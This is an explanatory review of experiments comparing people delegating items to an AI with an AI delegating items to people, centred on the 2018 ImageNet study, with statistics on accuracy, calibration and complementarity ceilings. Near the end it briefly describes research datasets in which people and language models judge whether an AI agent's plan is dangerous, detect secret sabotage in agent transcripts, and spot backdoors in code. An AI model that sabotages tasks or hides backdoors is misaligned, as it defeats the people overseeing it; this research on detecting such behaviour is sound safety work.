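# Experiments comparing human delegation to AI with AI delegation to humans

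## Two ways to divide items between a person and an AI

Human–AI delegation means dividing a task between a person and an AI system when either could do any part of it. If the task is to label a pile of photographs, for example, each photograph can go to the person or the AI. Researchers have run experiments on two ways to divide the items. Either the person chooses which ones to hand to the AI, or the AI chooses which ones to hand to the person. The researchers mainly measure how many of the final answers are right.

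A real example comes from wildlife research in the Serengeti, where motion-triggered cameras take far more pictures than rangers and scientists can look through. About seven in ten show no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. In the others, the animal may be far away, well camouflaged or partly out of the frame. Volunteers on a project called Snapshot Serengeti label the photos, and researchers have used those labels to build classifiers, programs that assign each picture to a category. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) compared volunteers with an AI classifier on the simplest question, whether a photo contains an animal. Individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the AI 97.2%. These averages are so close that they give little help in deciding whether a person or the AI should label a particular photo.

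An experiment can set up such a batch in four ways. The person can label everything, or the AI can. In human-led delegation, the person either answers each item (one unit of the task, here a single photo) or passes it to the AI. In AI-led delegation, called "inversion" in the original papers, the AI goes first, keeps some items and passes the rest to the person. The AI chooses only in a limited sense, since a fixed rule usually decides by comparing a number with a cut-off. The two solo arrangements are the baselines, because dividing the work improves accuracy only if the result is better than the stronger party's alone, though it may save somebody time even when accuracy doesn't improve.

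*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared all four arrangements on the same photos and found that the pair beat the AI working alone only when the AI delegated to the person.

### Delegation and advice

Delegation means handing an item to the other party, whose answer is then final. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, define a delegate as an AI agent that a person employs to act "without reviewing its choice". In the experiments of Fügener and colleagues, the answer options under each photo included a button for delegating the question to the AI. Participants who clicked it never saw the AI's answer, but it counted as their own and earned them the same payment if it was right.

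With advice, by contrast, the person reads the AI's answer and can reject it. Most AI systems in high-stakes work operate this way, such as the tools that give judges risk scores before a pretrial hearing.

Taking advice and delegating require different skills. Someone who takes advice can inspect the answer. If the program labels a photo "husky", they can check whether the dog looks like one. Someone who delegates has to predict, before there is an answer, which party is more likely to label the photo correctly. Poor advice does limited harm to a person who can spot a bad answer, but a poor delegate's mistakes go directly into the result. Findings about how people treat AI advice therefore don't automatically apply to delegation.

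Giving up the chance to check can make sense. Greenwood and colleagues point out that in some settings there is no time to confer before each action, as when a driver hands control to a semi-autonomous car. They also note that people may delegate to get more done. Reviewing every answer would take up much of the time saved.

Some set-ups mix the two. In the wildlife study, the system passed difficult photos to a person and could show its own guess alongside. The person still made the final decision, so this is AI-led delegation combined with advice. Bondi and colleagues showed some photos with the AI's guess, some with a notice that the AI had deferred, some with both and some with neither.

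### Items and jobs

Much of the older work on sharing tasks with machines deals with whole tasks. Since the psychologist Paul Fitts took up the problem in 1951, engineers have practised "function allocation", in which a designer decides in advance which functions of a system to automate. More recent research asks the public what they would delegate. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, collected about 1,000 survey responses on 100 tasks, from medical diagnosis to breaking up with a romantic partner. Respondents picked one of four degrees of delegation: no AI, a person who leads with AI help, an AI that leads with human help, or full automation. The second was the most popular, and no task had an average answer that favoured full automation.

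*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) separates three things that such a scale combines, namely how much of an activity the AI carries out, how involved the person stays, and who directs the work. People who wanted the AI to lead also tended to want more automation, but wanting to collaborate with the AI was not linked to wanting more automation. Similarly, in a delegation experiment, a person and an AI could each hand over thirty photos out of a hundred and produce quite different results because they picked different photos.

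Surveys of this kind measure what people want, not how accurate the resulting work would be. They also cover whole tasks rather than the individual items within them. If an AI labels photos better than people do on average, a manager who must assign the whole task to one or the other will choose the AI, and the photos that only a person would have labeled correctly will be mislabeled.

Fügener and colleagues argue that such photos should exist in most tasks of this sort. They start from what the economist David Autor calls Polanyi's paradox: people can do many things, such as recognising a face, without being able to state the rules they follow. Programmers can't copy rules that nobody can state, so a modern classifier works out its own from training examples. Because people and the classifier follow different rules, they ought to fail on different items. This is a good reason to expect some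 difference, but its size has to be measured item by item, because a classifier that learned from human labels could well pick up some human mistakes.

### The measurements

Accuracy is the share of items with a correct final answer. The image classifier that Fügener and colleagues used had an accuracy of 77% on 100 photos. A pair's accuracy is based on all its final answers, whether the person or the AI gave them.

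The delegation rate is the share of items that one party hands to the other. Bondi and colleagues set their system to pass on 1% of photos. Under-delegation means handing over fewer items than would maximise the pair's accuracy, so whether 1% is too low depends on how many of the system's mistakes the other party would have corrected.

A confidence score is a number the AI attaches to each answer, interpreted as the chance that the answer is correct. A classifier might label one photo "poodle" with a score of 0.95 and another "husky" with a score of 0.40. Two properties determine how useful these scores are.

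The first is calibration, which means that stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. For example, a classifier should be right on about 60% of the photos it scores at 0.6. In the experiment by Fügener and colleagues, the scores averaged 0.769 and the classifier got 77 of the 100 photos right. This shows calibration only on average. A program that gave every photo a score of 0.77 would match just as well, but it would be useless for choosing which photos to hand over.

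Such a program lacks discrimination, meaning higher confidence on the items it answers correctly than on those it answers wrongly. People can show discrimination too. In a second study, Fügener and colleagues asked participants to rate their certainty on each photo from 1 to 4. On the photos that one group kept for themselves, accuracy rose with their certainty, from 43% at a rating of 1 to 52% at 2, 68% at 3, and 87% at 4.

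Metaknowledge is knowing which items one will get right or wrong. For example, a labeller may never confuse a lion with a zebra but be very bad at identifying dog breeds. If she knows this, she can hand over the dog images. A colleague who is equally bad at breeds but feels sure of every answer lacks metaknowledge, even if the two have identical accuracy.

### Three conditions for a gain

Fügener and colleagues name three conditions that a pair must meet before delegation can lift it above its better member.

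Dividing items between a person and an AI can beat the better of the two working alone only if each gets some items right that the other gets wrong. Complementarity means that the two fail on different items. The ceiling is the accuracy the pair would reach if every item went to a party that gets it right, whenever at least one of them does. Suppose an AI gets eight photos out of ten right and a person gets seven. The ceiling is 100% if the person is right on both of the photos the AI misses, 90% if the person is right on one of them, and 80% if the person misses both.

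The delegator must also recognise where each party is stronger. Fügener and colleagues hold that self-knowledge matters most here, and suggest that the delegator keep an item when certain of the answer and delegate it when uncertain. They argue that delegating an item one would have got wrong can never lower the score, however weak the other party is, because at worst one wrong answer replaces another.

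That holds when the delegator is certain the answer would be wrong, but most real cases involve odds. A person who has a 60% chance of being right about a blurry photo should keep it if the AI has a 50% chance on photos like that, and pass it on if the AI has an 80% chance, so she also needs some idea of the AI's ability. Greenwood and colleagues include this in their mathematical model of delegation, where the person compares her own expected performance with the machine's. They add that, however well she knows herself, she can only sort cases by what she can observe, so she has to treat cases that look alike to her in the same way. A driver who doesn't know about a hidden driveway ahead will make the same choice on that road as on a safe one. Within any such group of lookalike cases, the person will hand over some she should have kept or keep some she should have handed over.

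Finally, the delegator must act on what it recognises. An AI does this with a line of code, but people have to come up with a sensible rule and be willing to follow it. A person who dislikes relying on a machine might keep items she knows she will probably get wrong.

All three conditions concern how the items are divided and who divides them. They rest on the assumption that the receiver does the work as well as it would have alone. This is a safe assumption for an AI that receives a photo, since the same picture goes through the same program. Whether it holds for a person has to be tested, and Bondi and colleagues found that what people learn about the AI's decision to defer affects their accuracy.

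### Where the two directions came from

AI-led delegation has the longer technical history, beginning with a machine that could decline to answer. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the field to two 1970 papers, one by Chow and one by Hellman. Chow's rule compares the average penalty for answering with the penalty for refusing. Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a right answer has none, and a refusal has a penalty of *c*. If the classifier's best answer has probability *p* of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *p*. This is lower than the penalty for refusing when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*. With a refusal penalty of 0.2, the classifier should answer only when *p* is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability doesn't matter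 as long as it is above the threshold, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

This is a threshold rule. The AI keeps an item if its confidence is above a set level and otherwise gives it up. Chow's *c* is a fixed penalty for giving up an item, regardless of what happens to it next. If a person then handles the item, the penalty becomes the chance that the person gets it wrong. For a person who is right 70% of the time, *c* is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.7, so the AI should hand over any item for which its confidence is below the person's average accuracy. Fügener and colleagues used this rule, with the average accuracy of people working alone as the threshold.

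Working systems were already passing items from a machine to a person decades ago. *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems* (Garris and Wilson, 1992), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, described a neural network that read hand-printed forms. When the network's strongest output for a character fell below a threshold, the character went to a human transcriber, who could use the surrounding text to identify it. Garris and Wilson acknowledged that the network had read some of these characters correctly, and that sending them to the transcriber added to the manual typing the system was meant to reduce.

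In that design, the person handles what the machine leaves. The idea that companies might deliberately organise decisions this way came later, and Fügener and colleagues credit it to a 2013 article by Andrew McAfee in *Harvard Business Review*. As they describe it, the algorithm does the work and can call on the person as an "exit option".

Research on how people use software was slower to allow for this. In *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use* (2021), Baird and Maruping objected that their field still treated information systems as passive tools. They proposed a theory in which systems can take on responsibility for tasks, and people and systems can delegate to each other. Fügener and colleagues had already compared the two directions of delegation in an experiment in August 2018.

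## The experiment that compared both directions

In August 2018, Fügener and colleagues tested both directions of delegation on the same 100 photographs. The classifier alone labelled 77.0% of them correctly, and people alone labelled 71.7%. People who could hand photos to the classifier reached 74.0%. When photos with uncertain classifications went from the classifier to people, accuracy was 87.0%, 13 percentage points higher than when people delegated. Both directions used the same classifier and workers from the same pool.

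### The photos, the program and the workers

Fügener and colleagues took their 100 photos of animals and everyday objects from ImageNet, a database of tens of millions of pictures that people have sorted into categories, or classes. The photos came from the part of ImageNet used for competitions in which programs assign each picture to one of 1,000 classes. A photo can be hard to classify because the object is small or partly hidden, because the classes are similar, as dog breeds are, or because the viewer has never heard of the right class. To deal with this last problem, the researchers showed ten possible classes next to each photo, one of them correct, each with its name and 13 example pictures. For a photo of a poodle, a worker might see 13 poodles, 13 boxers, 13 Siberian huskies and so on, and would answer by clicking on one of these sets. A worker who clicked at random would be right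 one time in ten.

The AI was Inception v3, a neural network for recognising images that its developers described in 2016. It scores each of 1,000 classes and gives the highest-scoring one as its answer. It classified 77 of the 100 photos correctly, and the right class was among its top five for 94. The researchers don't describe giving it a shortlist of ten classes like the workers', so it didn't do quite the same task. A shortlist could not have made it less accurate, because a class that scores highest among all 1,000 also scores highest among any ten that include it. The 77% may therefore understate how well it would have done with one.

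The workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs. They needed at least 90% positive reviews and had to pass a short quiz and label one practice photo correctly. The researchers randomly assigned 449 workers to three groups, with 149 working alone, 154 in the human-led group and 146 in the AI-led group. Everyone went through all 100 photos in random order without learning which answers were right. Each worker received 50 cents for taking part and 5 cents per correct answer, plus a dollar if they could guess afterwards how many photos they had got right, to within five. The average worker earned $4.45 and took just under an hour.

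In the human-led group, the button labelled "Delegate this question to the AI" appeared at a random position among the answers. These workers learned at the start how accurate the AI was. Delegated answers earned the same five cents, so they had no financial reason to prefer their own.

The 146 workers in the AI-led group saw the same thing as the people working alone. They had no button, labelled all 100 photos themselves and didn't know that the experiment involved delegation. The researchers built the AI-led results afterwards by pairing each worker with the classifier, so no photo actually passed from the AI to a person. They counted the worker's answer where the classifier's confidence in its best answer was below 0.717, the average accuracy of the people working alone, and the classifier's answer everywhere else. This produced 146 combined sets of answers, one for each pair.

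### The results

| Arrangement | Workers | Average accuracy | Spread (standard deviation) | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 149 | 71.7% | 13.2 points | 31% and 100% |
| Human-led delegation | 154 | 74.0% | 10.1 points | 25% and 99% |
| AI alone | none | 77.0% | none | none |
| AI-led delegation | 146 | 87.0% | 4.2 points | 71% and 98% |

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) reported the same averages and spreads in the first version of the work, *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*. The abstract of the journal article describes the same pattern without giving figures.

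The researchers publicly registered their predictions before the experiment. They expected AI-led delegation to beat both the AI alone and human-led delegation, and it did. They also expected people with the button to do better than people without it. Those with the button scored 2.37 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .120). If the button made no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. Judging by the spreads and group sizes, the true gain could plausibly be anything from zero to about five points.

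The option to delegate to the AI probably helps people a little, so Fügener and colleagues' statement in the journal abstract that people "did not benefit from delegation to the AI" is too strong. The first version of their paper included another experiment with 604 workers, in which only some could delegate during the last 50 photos. The option to delegate raised accuracy by 5.4 points, a clearly significant difference. In January 2021 they repeated the comparison with low-resolution copies of the photos and found a gain of about three points (*p* = .093). In none of these experiments were people who could delegate clearly more accurate than the AI working alone.

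That is a low standard, because a worker could reach 77% by delegating all 100 photos to the AI. This would have earned $4.35 before any bonus, close to the average pay, for a few minutes' work. In a later repeat of the human-led condition, at least one person delegated everything. Most people kept the great majority of the photos, and in 2018 they were right on 74.9% of those they kept. Overconfidence may partly explain this. Fügener and colleagues found that workers overestimated their number of correct answers by 8% on average. Someone who got 72 photos right would then believe they had got about 78, and would see no reason to delegate everything to an AI that gets 77.

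AI-led delegation outperformed people alone by 15.4 points and outperformed human-led delegation by 13.0, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance (*p* < .001). The researchers also report effect sizes, which divide the difference between two groups by the typical spread within them. By convention, an effect size above 0.8 is large. They give 1.67 for the comparison with people alone and 1.56 for the comparison with human-led delegation, but they probably swapped the two, since their own averages and spreads produce the reverse. Both effects are very large either way. The effect size for the button was 0.20, which is small.

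In the first version, the AI-led gain came entirely from the photos that the classifier passed to people. The classifier was right on 98.6% of the photos it kept, which, with only 100 photos in total, must mean one mistake among 69 to 74 photos. Its other 22 mistakes were therefore all among the 26 to 31 photos that went to people, and on its own it would have got between four and nine of those right. The workers got ten more of them right on average, which raised overall accuracy from 77% to 87%.

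The same arithmetic explains why the AI-led scores were so close together. The classifier answered the same 70 or so photos for every pair, almost all correctly, so a worker could affect only the remaining 30 or so. Even a worker who clicked at random would have got about three of those right, giving the pair a score between 71% and 76%. Only three of the 146 pairs scored below the AI alone. Fügener and colleagues conclude that the AI gains even from working with weak partners. The figures support this, but mainly because the rule leaves a weak partner so few photos to decide. In the human-led group, a careless worker could keep all 100 photos, and the lowest score was 25%.

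### Which photos people handed over

To see why people gained so little from the button, Fügener and colleagues looked at which photos people handed over. They measured a photo's difficulty by the share of people working alone who labelled it correctly, and its delegation rate by the share of workers in the human-led group who pressed the button for it. Because the two numbers come from different people, a few careless workers can't have created a link between them.

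Across all 100 photos, people handed over the harder ones slightly more often, as one would hope. The researchers then split the photos at 70%, close to the average accuracy of people working alone. This gave 41 hard items, which fewer than 70% of people had labelled correctly, and 59 easy ones. They fitted a separate straight line to each group. For the easy photos, with both quantities written as proportions between 0 and 1, the line was

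delegation rate = 0.557 − 0.535 × accuracy

According to this line, about 18% of workers would hand over a photo that 70% of people can label, and about 2% would hand over one that everybody can label. People therefore kept more of the photos as they got easier. For the hard photos, the line was

delegation rate = 0.169 + 0.029 × accuracy

Among hard photos, difficulty made no detectable difference to whether workers delegated them. About 17% of workers would hand over a photo that only one person in ten can label, and about 19% would hand over one that six in ten can label.

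With perfect delegation, every worker would hand over exactly the photos they would have got wrong. A photo that 20% of people can label would then go to the AI 80% of the time, and the line would have a slope of −1 throughout. The actual slope was about half as steep on the easy photos and nowhere near −1 on the hard ones. More than 80% of workers kept a photo that only 20% could label, and most of them will have got it wrong.

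With only 41 hard photos, the flat line could be due to chance. Its standard error of 0.104 puts the true slope between about −0.18 and 0.24, which allows a gentle decline but rules out one as steep as on the easy photos. The exact position of the split matters less. The slope need not change suddenly at 70%, because a smooth curve that levels off as photos get harder would look much the same when cut in two.

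Difficulty here is also an average over many people, so a dog breeder may be right to keep a terrier photo that most people mislabel. But if many workers had known which hard photos they personally could label, more of them would have kept the photos that more people can label, and the line would have sloped downwards.

Workers seem to have been able to tell easy photos from hard ones, but not hard photos from nearly impossible ones. This explains the flat line better than a simple dislike of the AI does. Workers who recognised the hardest photos but were reluctant to delegate them would have delegated less at every level of difficulty, but they would still have delegated the hardest photos most. To test this explanation, Fügener and colleagues asked people in their second study how certain they were.

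### The AI-led results as a calculation

Because the researchers built the AI-led results afterwards, the workers in that group did the same job as the people working alone, with the same photos, instructions and pay. The 15-point gap between the two therefore comes entirely from the choice of whose answer to count on each photo, not from people trying harder or slacking because a machine was involved. The researchers also set the cut-off fairly, taking it from the people working alone and then applying it to a different group.

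The comparison between the two directions is less even. People in the human-led group decided 100 times whether to press a button to delegate a photo, and having that option may have changed how carefully they looked at the photos they kept. In the AI-led group, nobody's behaviour had a chance to change. The human-led group's 74.0% was measured while people were delegating, whereas the AI-led group's 87.0% is a prediction of how the arrangement would perform if people treated delegated photos like any others.

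People might work differently if they really received only the photos the AI delegated. They would see about 30 doubtful photos in a row, without the easy ones in between. They might look more closely because the job is shorter, or they might get discouraged. Knowing that the AI had passed a photo on might also influence their answer. At five cents per correct answer, the average worker would earn less than a dollar from the delegated photos, compared with about $3.60 for labelling all 100. An employer would probably have to pay more per photo, which could also affect how hard people try.

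In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) found that developers of systems that delegate to people generally made this assumption, that people perform the same whether or not an AI has chosen their items. The developers tested their systems on simulated human answers, or on answers from people who had worked without AI. Hemmer and colleagues found only two earlier behavioural experiments on AI-led delegation, the one described in this section and the wildlife study by Bondi and colleagues. Only the wildlife study showed participants that a machine had deferred to them.

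Accounts of the 2018 experiment tend to leave out that the people in its 146 pairs didn't know they were in a team. In *How Can Humans Work With Artificial Intelligence?*, a summary for a general audience on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, the researchers wrote that "the AI told the humans what to do and when to do it", but no AI told these workers anything. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) lists the study among the evidence that human–AI teams outperform AI models. The study is good evidence that a very simple rule can combine the answers of people and a classifier into something better than either. Because the workers didn't know about the pairing, it is weaker evidence about teams.

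The AI also had a rule to follow, which the researchers had written with a cut-off based on the measured accuracy of people like its partners. The human delegators knew the AI's average accuracy and had to work out for themselves when to delegate. The 13-point gap is therefore between a designed rule and untrained judgement, and it doesn't show how well people could delegate with a good rule and some practice.

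### How far the result reaches

Fügener and colleagues deliberately chose an everyday task, recognising things like dogs and teapots, which requires no training. They reasoned that findings from such a task would apply to specialised work better than findings from specialised work would apply to everyday tasks. They still list the choice as a limitation, since a specialised setting could strengthen or weaken the effects, and suggest repeating the experiment with dedicated workers and decisions that have serious consequences.

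Their other stated limitation is the use of crowd workers, who may be careless and don't represent the general population. When the researchers repeated the human-led condition in February 2021, with a higher basic fee, average accuracy was 53.4%, more than 20 points lower than in 2018. They attribute the drop to carelessness among online workers during the pandemic. The delegation rate, at 12.0%, hardly changed from their earlier studies. Because of such swings, they make no claims about absolute levels, such as how many items people in general would delegate, and rely only on differences between groups tested at the same time. Even those differences partly depend on how careful the workers are, because careless workers will get fewer of the AI's doubtful photos right, which reduces the gain from AI-led delegation.

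The researchers don't discuss the limitation of using only 100 photos. Their statistical tests account for chance in which workers took part, but treat the AI's 77% as a fixed number. With a different 100 photos from the same source, the classifier could easily have scored 73% or 81%, and people's scores might not have changed in the same way. The ten-point gain from AI-led delegation is too large to be explained by the choice of photos, but the three-point shortfall of human-led delegation is not. The later studies used the same photos, so they can't show whether that shortfall would appear with others.

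The classifier, Inception v3, is also old. It dates from 2015–16, and the researchers could fairly describe it at the time as one of the best image classifiers. Its 23 mistakes left people plenty to correct, whereas a classifier that got 95 of the photos right would leave at most five points to gain, however well it delegated. The result also depended on this network giving low scores to nearly all the photos it got wrong. Fügener and colleagues write in their summary for practitioners that "modern AI" delegates well because it knows what it does and doesn't know, but they had tested only this one program.

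## How much a perfect division of items could gain

In the 2018 experiment, no division of the photos between the worker and the classifier could have produced a perfect score, because both misclassified some of the same photos. Whether 87.0% is a good result for AI-led delegation depends on how many photos at least one of them classified correctly.

### What a handover gains

Who answers an item, the person or the AI, affects accuracy only when exactly one of them would get it right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) sorts these items by what happens when the AI hands them to the person. The "opportunity" is the share of items that only the person gets right, so handing them over corrects mistakes. The "risk" is the share that only the AI gets right, so handing them over creates mistakes. A pair has complementarity when both shares are above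 zero. If the opportunity is zero, the AI can answer every item with no loss of accuracy, and if the risk is zero, the person can.

The highest accuracy a pair can reach is the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity (the share of items only the person gets right). This always equals the person's accuracy plus the risk (the share only the AI gets right). The pair can therefore outperform its better member by at most the smaller of these two shares.

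A real delegator hands over a mixture of items, and the gain is

gain = share of items handed over × (receiver's accuracy on them − giver's accuracy on them)

This is the change from the score the giver would have had by keeping every item. Both accuracies are measured only on the items handed over, so a receiver who is less accurate overall can still raise the score.

Suppose a person and an AI have ten photos to label. The AI would get photos 9 and 10 wrong, and the person would get 1, 2 and 10 wrong. Alone, the AI would score 8 and the person would score 7. Photo 10 is the only one they would both get wrong, so a perfect division of the photos between them would score 9.

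| Who delegates | Photos handed over | Giver's accuracy on them | Receiver's accuracy on them | Gain | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 8, 9 and 10 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1 | 9 |
| Person | 3 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 7 |
| Person | 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 8 |
| Person | 1 and 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 9 |
| Person | 9 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0.1 × −1 = −0.1 | 6 |

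The AI reaches the ceiling even though it hands over photo 8, which it would have got right, because the person gets it right too. Handing over photo 10 doesn't lower the score either. A delegator can be fairly careless and still do well, as long as the receiver can handle the items that didn't need handing over.

The person who hands over only photo 1 has chosen a good photo to delegate but has delegated too few. This under-delegation leaves the pair with a score of 8, the same as the AI would have scored alone. Under the formula, someone who hands over 5% of the items can gain at most five percentage points, even by choosing perfectly.

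### The ceiling in the 2018 experiment

Fügener and colleagues calculated that a perfect division of their 100 photos between people and the AI would average 89.9% accuracy, which is 12.9 percentage points above the AI alone and 18.2 points above people alone.

If the two parties' errors had been independent, meaning that the photos the classifier missed were no harder for people than any others, the ceiling would have been higher. People were wrong on 28.3% of photos and the classifier on 23%, so both would have been wrong on about 6.5%:

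ceiling with independent errors = 1 − 0.283 × 0.23 = 0.935, or 93.5%

People and the classifier were both wrong on 10.1% of the photos. The averages imply that people correctly labelled about 56% of the photos the classifier missed and about 76% of those it got right. The argument that people and classifiers fail on different items because they follow different rules is therefore partly right, but some photos were probably hard for both.

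AI-led delegation raised accuracy by 10.0 points over the AI alone, about 78% of the 12.9 points available. The classifier handed over between 26 and 31 photos, so people must have been about 32 to 39 points more accurate than it was on those photos. The classifier kept only one photo that it got wrong, which accounts for at most one of the missing 2.9 points. The other two or so probably come from photos that it had right but handed to people who got them wrong.

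Measured against people working without the button, human-led delegation gained only 2.4 of the 18.2 points available, or about 13%.

The ceiling is slightly higher than any delegator could achieve, because it includes lucky guesses. With ten classes, a worker who guessed at random on all 23 of the classifier's mistakes would get two or three right, but nobody could know in advance which ones. The gap is larger with yes-or-no questions. An AI that is right 90% of the time has a ceiling of 95% when paired with a coin flip, because the coin would be right on about half of the AI's mistakes.

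### When items look alike to the delegator

Reaching the ceiling requires knowing, for every item, whether the person or the AI would get it right. Suppose that photos 1 and 9 in the ten-photo example look equally doubtful to the person. If she hands over both, the pair gets photo 1 right and photo 9 wrong, and if she keeps both, the reverse happens. Her own ceiling is therefore 8, which she reaches by handing over photo 2, although the photos and the AI are the same as before.

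In the model by Greenwood and colleagues, whoever does better on average in a group of lookalike items, or category, handles the whole group. In terms of accuracy, the best possible result is

best accuracy = sum over all categories of (share of items in the category × the higher of the two accuracies there)

This equals the ceiling if every item has its own category, and the accuracy of the better party alone if all items look alike. The same limit applies to an AI that delegates by confidence score, because it has to treat items with the same score alike.

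A designer usually can't change what the person is able to see, but can build the machine to suit her. The example that Greenwood and colleagues work through is abstract, but it fits the AI shopping agent they discuss elsewhere, where the right answer is the most that a shopper should pay for an item. The shopper knows which of four kinds of need she has, and the agent knows which of four states the market is in. All 16 combinations are equally likely, and these are the right prices:

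| | Market A | Market B | Market C | Market D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Need 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Need 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Need 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The penalty for a wrong price is the square of the error. The shopper can't see the market, so her best choice is the average of each row. This is always correct for need 3 but often far off for the others, and her average penalty is 204. An ordinary agent, built to do as well as possible alone, picks the average of each column and has a penalty of 202. If the shopper keeps need 3 and delegates the rest, the penalty drops to 54.5.

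The ordinary agent still does worse than it could, because its prices allow for a need that it never has to handle. In market D it offers 10, although the right price is 0 for every need she delegates. An agent built only for needs 1, 2 and 4 offers 0 there, and the pair's penalty falls to 5.3. Alone, this second agent would have a penalty of about 268, so a buyer who tested each agent without the human would choose the ordinary one, even though the pair does better with the second.

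Greenwood and colleagues prove that the ordinary machine can be worse than the best delegate by an arbitrarily large margin. They also prove that finding the best delegate is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. One shortcut is to release an ordinary machine, see where people use it, rebuild it for those cases and repeat. In their simulations this often came close to the best design, but it can get stuck on a worse one. A company that wants to maximize use of its agent may also choose a worse design than a company that wants the best joint result.

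These results come from a model, with no human participants, and assume that the person knows whether they or the AI does better in each category. When the AI delegates, the roles are reversed, so by the same reasoning, workers who will receive only the photos the classifier is unsure about should practise on such photos.

### When the AI is far more accurate

A pair can gain at most the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of the items it gets wrong that the person would get right, so a more accurate AI usually leaves less to gain. A person who is much less accurate overall can still improve on the AI's accuracy, because they may be right on some of those items.

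Earlier experiments suggested that a strong AI and a person often do worse together than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. According to *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025), the combinations did slightly worse on average than the better party alone (effect size −0.23). Combining the two helped when people alone did better than the AI alone (0.46), but hurt when the AI alone did better (−0.54).

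A low ceiling can't explain such losses, because the ceiling is never below the better party's own accuracy. The people and AI systems must have combined their answers badly. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalyzes the same research, which it treats as studies of people receiving AI advice, so its results may not apply to delegation. Most of the experiments gave participants little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. Those that told participants which answers were right had somewhat better combined results, but the reanalysis describes this difference as tentative.

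Two studies from 2026 measured the highest accuracy that a perfect division of questions between people and language models could reach. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared crowd workers with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about facts, science, long texts and deception. The workers' majority answer was right on 49.9% of the 952 test questions, and the model was right on 68.9%. Only the workers were right on 85 questions (8.9%), so giving them those questions and the model the rest would have raised accuracy to 77.8%. This would have removed more than a quarter of the model's mistakes, even though the workers were 19 points less accurate overall.

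Shi and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, used 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous. The workers' most common answer was right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. The ceiling for a perfect division of the questions between them was 78.0%. The figures for independent errors in this table, and most of those in the last column, follow from the published accuracies.

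| Study | People alone | AI alone | Ceiling with independent errors | Actual ceiling | AI's mistakes that people got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fügener and colleagues | 71.7% | 77.0% | 93.5% | 89.9% | 56% |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 84.4% | 77.8% | 29% |
| Shi and colleagues | 62.5% | 65.3% | 87.0% | 78.0% | 37% |

Human and AI errors overlapped in all three studies. We can learn little about progress in AI from the differences between the studies, because the tasks differ and the two later studies count the joint answer of several people, usually three, as the human answer. To get those results, an employer would have to pay for several people's answers to each question.

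Both teams then tested rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, using answers they had already collected, as in the 2018 experiment. The best rule that Xu and colleagues tried reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points out of a possible 8.9. It chose the workers' answer on just 9 of the 85 questions that only the workers got right, because the model was fairly confident about most of the other 76. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their study was far too small to detect such a small gain reliably, and that experts might have added more than crowd workers.

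Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better party alone. A perfect division of items could have raised accuracy substantially in these studies, but the rules did not identify the right items to delegate.

Some of that room may also be due to luck. The largest gap that Xu and colleagues found between the AI alone and the ceiling was 21.9 points, on 64 transcripts in which an AI agent might be secretly sabotaging its task. The workers were right on only 42.2% of these. If the only possible answers were "suspicious" and "not suspicious", replacing the workers with coin flips would have produced a gap of about 21 points. The pattern in the disagreements is better evidence of complementarity than the size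 of the gap. When the researchers read through them, they found that people noticed signs of everyday fraud, while the model detected sabotage hidden in routine operations.

Shi and colleagues also compared human-AI pairs with a pair of AIs. On test questions, the ceiling was 74.9% for Sonnet paired with Google's Gemini, against 78.1% to 79.1% when either model was paired with people. The two models shared more mistakes with each other than either did with people.

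Showing people the AI's suggestions can reduce this advantage. When workers saw three possible answers from Sonnet, their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The highest accuracy that a perfect division of questions could reach therefore falls from 78.0% to about 72%. The workers may not have been assigned to the two conditions at random, so some of the drop could reflect differences between the groups.

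All these ceilings come from tasks that the researchers chose because the AI still made many mistakes. Shi and colleagues required datasets on which their screening model scored below 70%, and they rejected datasets most often because the AI was already close to perfect. On one test of spotting hidden backdoors in computer code, the AI scored 95.8%. Xu and colleagues left a set of factual questions out of their comparison because GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of them right, while the workers got 81.7%. Perfect delegation could have added at most 1.7 points to the AI's score on those questions.

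## How an AI chooses which items to hand to people

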